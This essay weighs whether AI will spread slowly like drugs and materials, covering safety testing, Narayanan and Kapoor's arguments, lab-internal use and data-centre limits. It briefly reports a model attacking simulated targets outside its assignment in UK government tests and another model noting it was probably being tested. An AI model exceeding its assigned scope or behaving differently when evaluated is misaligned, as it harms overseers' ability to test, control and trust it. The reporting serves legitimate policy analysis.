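Weak models are the easiest to approve. If experts remove a model's safeguards, try hard to get it to plan a cyberattack, and fail, a regulator has good reason to think that ordinary criminals would fail too. This reasoning no longer applies once a model can do the dangerous task, as OpenAI accepts that Astra can. Approval then depends on whether the safeguards will prevent misuse, which is much harder to test.

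Some dangerous behaviour is nonetheless quick to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the company's cyber classifiers turned off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 40 runs of each model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large, and computers can do them in parallel. But nobody has agreed what rate is too high, and OpenAI had released Astra by the time the institute published its results.

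Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 3 million independent prompts, its rate of dangerous answers is probably below one in a million, by the rule of three. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Real users are also not a random sample, since some search for weaknesses on purpose, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can publish it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and notes that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It has proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it.

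The model may also behave differently during a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. Drug regulators have never faced this problem, because a drug cannot detect that it is in a clinical trial.

All these tests are surrogate endpoints, because they stand in for the outcome regulators most want to prevent, which is a catastrophe. Doctors can check a surrogate against deaths in a large trial, but nobody can check AI tests against catastrophes, and the smaller incidents of 2026 are too few to use instead. A regulator could use today's tests to refuse a model that fails badly, but not yet to certify that a highly capable model is safe. The tests are therefore better suited to a short review in which officials must find a specific danger than to an FDA-style process in which the developer must prove safety.

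## The argument from slow technologies to slow AI, and the replies

Developers can release most AI models without waiting for a regulator, but many people still expect AI to change the world slowly because earlier technologies did. Their argument has three steps.

1. Important technologies have taken decades to get from discovery to wide use.
2. AI is an important technology.
3. So AI will probably take decades to transform the economy.

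The drug and materials cases support the first premise, which some people hold on more general grounds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that it takes "decades, essentially a human lifetime" to deploy a technology widely enough to reshape the world's economy.

The cases support this premise less firmly than people often assume. A drug usually takes eight to ten years from its first human trial to approval, but neodymium magnets went from discovery to commercial production in two years. A drug is also a single product, so its closest equivalent in AI is one application, such as software that reads brain scans, rather than AI as a whole.

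The argument also depends on the date of discovery. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, and Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Counting forty years from the perceptron gives 1998, and from the transformer, 2057.

More importantly, the conclusion follows only if whatever delayed the earlier technologies will also delay AI. For example, new steels for power stations had to wait for years-long creep tests, which chatbots don't need.

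### Narayanan and Kapoor's version

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, try to identify causes of delay that do apply to AI. They predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI's transformative economic and social effects will take decades. They use "normal" to mean a tool that people can control, as opposed to a superintelligence that acts on its own. The term doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

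"AI as Normal Technology" separates three things that people often treat as one, each with its own limits on speed. *Methods* are general advances, such as language models. *Applications* are products built with those methods, such as a code editor. *Adoption* is the decision by a person or company to use a product, and it leads to wider changes in how organisations work.

Applications are slow to develop when mistakes can cause serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practice, but this took more than two decades because engineers could not let bad versions drive on public roads and learn from their crashes.

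Adoption is slow because people have to reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity barely raised measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. No regulator caused this delay, so it has little in common with the delay a drug trial causes.

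The drug cases are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about safety. The two listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, partly because complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had done well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to remain normal wherever errors have serious consequences, partly because regulators such as the FDA enforce caution.

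They also argue that AI will need experiments on people or organisations to make many new discoveries in fields from medicine to economic policy, and that societies won't let companies scale up these experiments quickly.

They have since clarified and slightly qualified their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said they expected 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they explained that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs and the economy but not to misuse, because a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using AI in an attack. In a newsletter post in May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues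 accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that AI agents can work almost alone for very long periods on certain tasks.

None of this changes their main forecast, which is that AI's effects will be slow even if methods advance arbitrarily fast. People who cite drug trials to argue that powerful AI is itself decades away are making a different claim.

### Use inside the laboratory

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

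A new drug is of almost no use to its maker before approval, but an AI developer can use a model inside its own laboratory before anyone else has access. No law stopped OpenAI's staff from using GPT-4 during the seven months between its training and its release. A 30-day government review before release would not slow AI research if researchers could use the model during the review.

This matters most if each model helps to build the next. *Lab vs. Life* examines whether every advance in AI has to wait for wide adoption of the last one. Suppose a laboratory needs a year to build each model and customers need five years to adopt it. Four generations would take 19 years if each had to wait for adoption of the last, but four years if none did. Developers do not wait this long now, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about three months of each other.

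Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI laboratories lack some of the information their systems need. Much of what a company knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each firm. This would slow AI in insurance or construction more than in AI research, where the work is done in the laboratories.

Research inside a laboratory also has limits. If half the time needed to build a model goes into experiments and training on a fixed supply of chips, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. Safety problems can also stop work before release, as when OpenAI paused training in September 2026, although no approval rule was involved.

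### Users and working hours

Software can reach its users as soon as a company releases it. In February 2026, just over three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI said that more than 900 million people used it each week. But when the US Census Bureau surveyed businesses around the start of 2026, only about 18 per cent said they used AI.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because anyone in the world who uses ChatGPT once in a week counts as a weekly user, while most American firms are small and may have little use for it. Still, the gap is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, because people can try a chatbot long before their employers change how they work. But the ChatGPT figure supports the other side, because access, price and equipment delayed the spread of earlier technologies and have barely delayed this one.

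Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people got about 25 per cent more done in each hour they used it. At that rate, workers would have to use AI for 40 per cent of their hours to raise productivity by 10 per cent. This calculation would no longer hold if AI did whole jobs without a person, because its contribution would not depend on how many hours people used it.

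Companies can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption by changing the product. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users chose one on a given day. GPT-5 then began selecting the model automatically, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share using one rose to 7 per cent within days. The low share before GPT-5 supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the quick rise shows that habits can change without years of learning.

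Medicine tests Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about safety. They point out that only about 12 per cent of US doctors in a 2024 survey used chatbots to help with diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. By 2026, about half of US doctors seemed to use the clinical tool OpenEvidence. The surveys covered different things, so they do not measure a trend, but medical device rules have clearly not kept AI out of clinics. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that most of these uses are mundane and that doctors still make the decisions and face the lawsuits.

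The wider economy had changed little by spring 2026. Even the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), who thinks AI is abnormal because cars never "transform[ed] themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", agrees that its effects on jobs have been slow so far. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he noted that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Slow adoption would explain this, but so would the possibility that AI capable of replacing workers was only just arriving.

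### Competition between governments

Governments might loosen their rules to keep up with rivals. The EU's delay to its rules for high-risk AI is weak evidence of this, because a main reason for the delay was missing technical standards.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to abandon AI safety, because a country that lets companies deploy unsafe AI will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself. Their argument excludes military AI. They compare AI to nuclear power, where countries never raced to abandon safety, although they had raced to build nuclear weapons. They also note that US state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024 despite constant talk of a race with China. In June 2026 the US government tightened control over its own companies when it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

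Even if governments did compete, they could remove only the delays their rules caused. Arizona had few rules, and driverless taxis still took five years to arrive there.

### Cures, reactors and factories

If "transformative" means longer lives, cheaper energy or new industrial materials, the tests that slow drugs and materials would also slow AI's transformative effects. Even if AI could discover drugs instantly, they would still need years of human trials. If an AI designed a better nuclear reactor tomorrow, its builders might have to use already qualified alloys or wait years for a new one to be qualified, as engineers did for Alloy 617.

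Software, office work and cyberattacks don't need the long physical tests that new medicines and materials do. AI could therefore transform some industries, or cause serious harm, years before it has much effect on life expectancy.

### Power, land and permits

AI also depends on physical things that take time to build. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Data centres, the buildings that house these chips, need land, permits and large amounts of electricity.

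On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid, and no more data centres could move forward until the audit was complete, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The state's record demand was 91 gigawatts. Developers will probably never build much of what they have requested power for. Some may apply in several places for one project, so Texas law now makes them disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

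Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that ERCOT, the grid operator, aimed to finish the audit by December. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who wants an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Developers can avoid the pause by generating their own power on site or building in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York had begun a year-long halt in July.

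Voters in ten states then considered 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Several of the successful measures apply only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period such as 180 days, so Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerates when it describes them all as bans or halts. Despite its headline, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six places that banned construction outright.

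A 25-megawatt cap is still severe for AI companies, because a one-gigawatt site uses forty times as much power. However, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than 300 local bans had so far delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. State laws also protect many projects that already have approval, so the new measures will mostly affect data centres planned for later years.

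A developer that doubles its computing capacity every year will have ten times as much in 3.3 years. If shortages of power and permits cut its growth to 50 per cent a year, the same increase will take 5.7 years. The delay of 2.4 years would matter a great deal to the company, but it is much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor predict for AI's economic effects.

### Forecasts that would separate the two views

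Both sides expect AI to score better on tests, so better scores would not settle the dispute. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reported that one of their January forecasts for the year, on the length of software task AI can complete, already looked too cautious by early March. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, did well with forecasts he made in 2021. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* describes how he foresaw models that write "notes to self" and teams of agents that check each other's work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that he was much less accurate about AI's effects on society and that he has conceded this.

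The table lists forecasts on which the two sides should differ by about 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor made the predictions about elections and persuasion themselves, and most of the other entries follow from the two arguments.

| What to measure | If AI is a normal technology | If AI spreads much faster |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth | Within its past range | Well above it |
| AI at work | Mostly helps people with their tasks | Does many whole jobs |
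| High-stakes decisions | People keep control | Organisations let AI decide alone |
| Forecasting elections | No better than trained teams with simple tools | Clearly better |
| Persuading people to act against their own interests | No better than trained people | Clearly better |
| AI research | Automation increases gradually | Progress speeds up sharply, even with the same chips |

Some of these need careful definitions. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor would not be impressed by an AI that persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

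AI research should give the earliest evidence, because a laboratory can adopt its own model without waiting for customers or regulators. If AI did most of the research and progress still did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's view. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be refuted only if research sped up and companies in ordinary industries also handed over important work within a few years of AI becoming able to do it.
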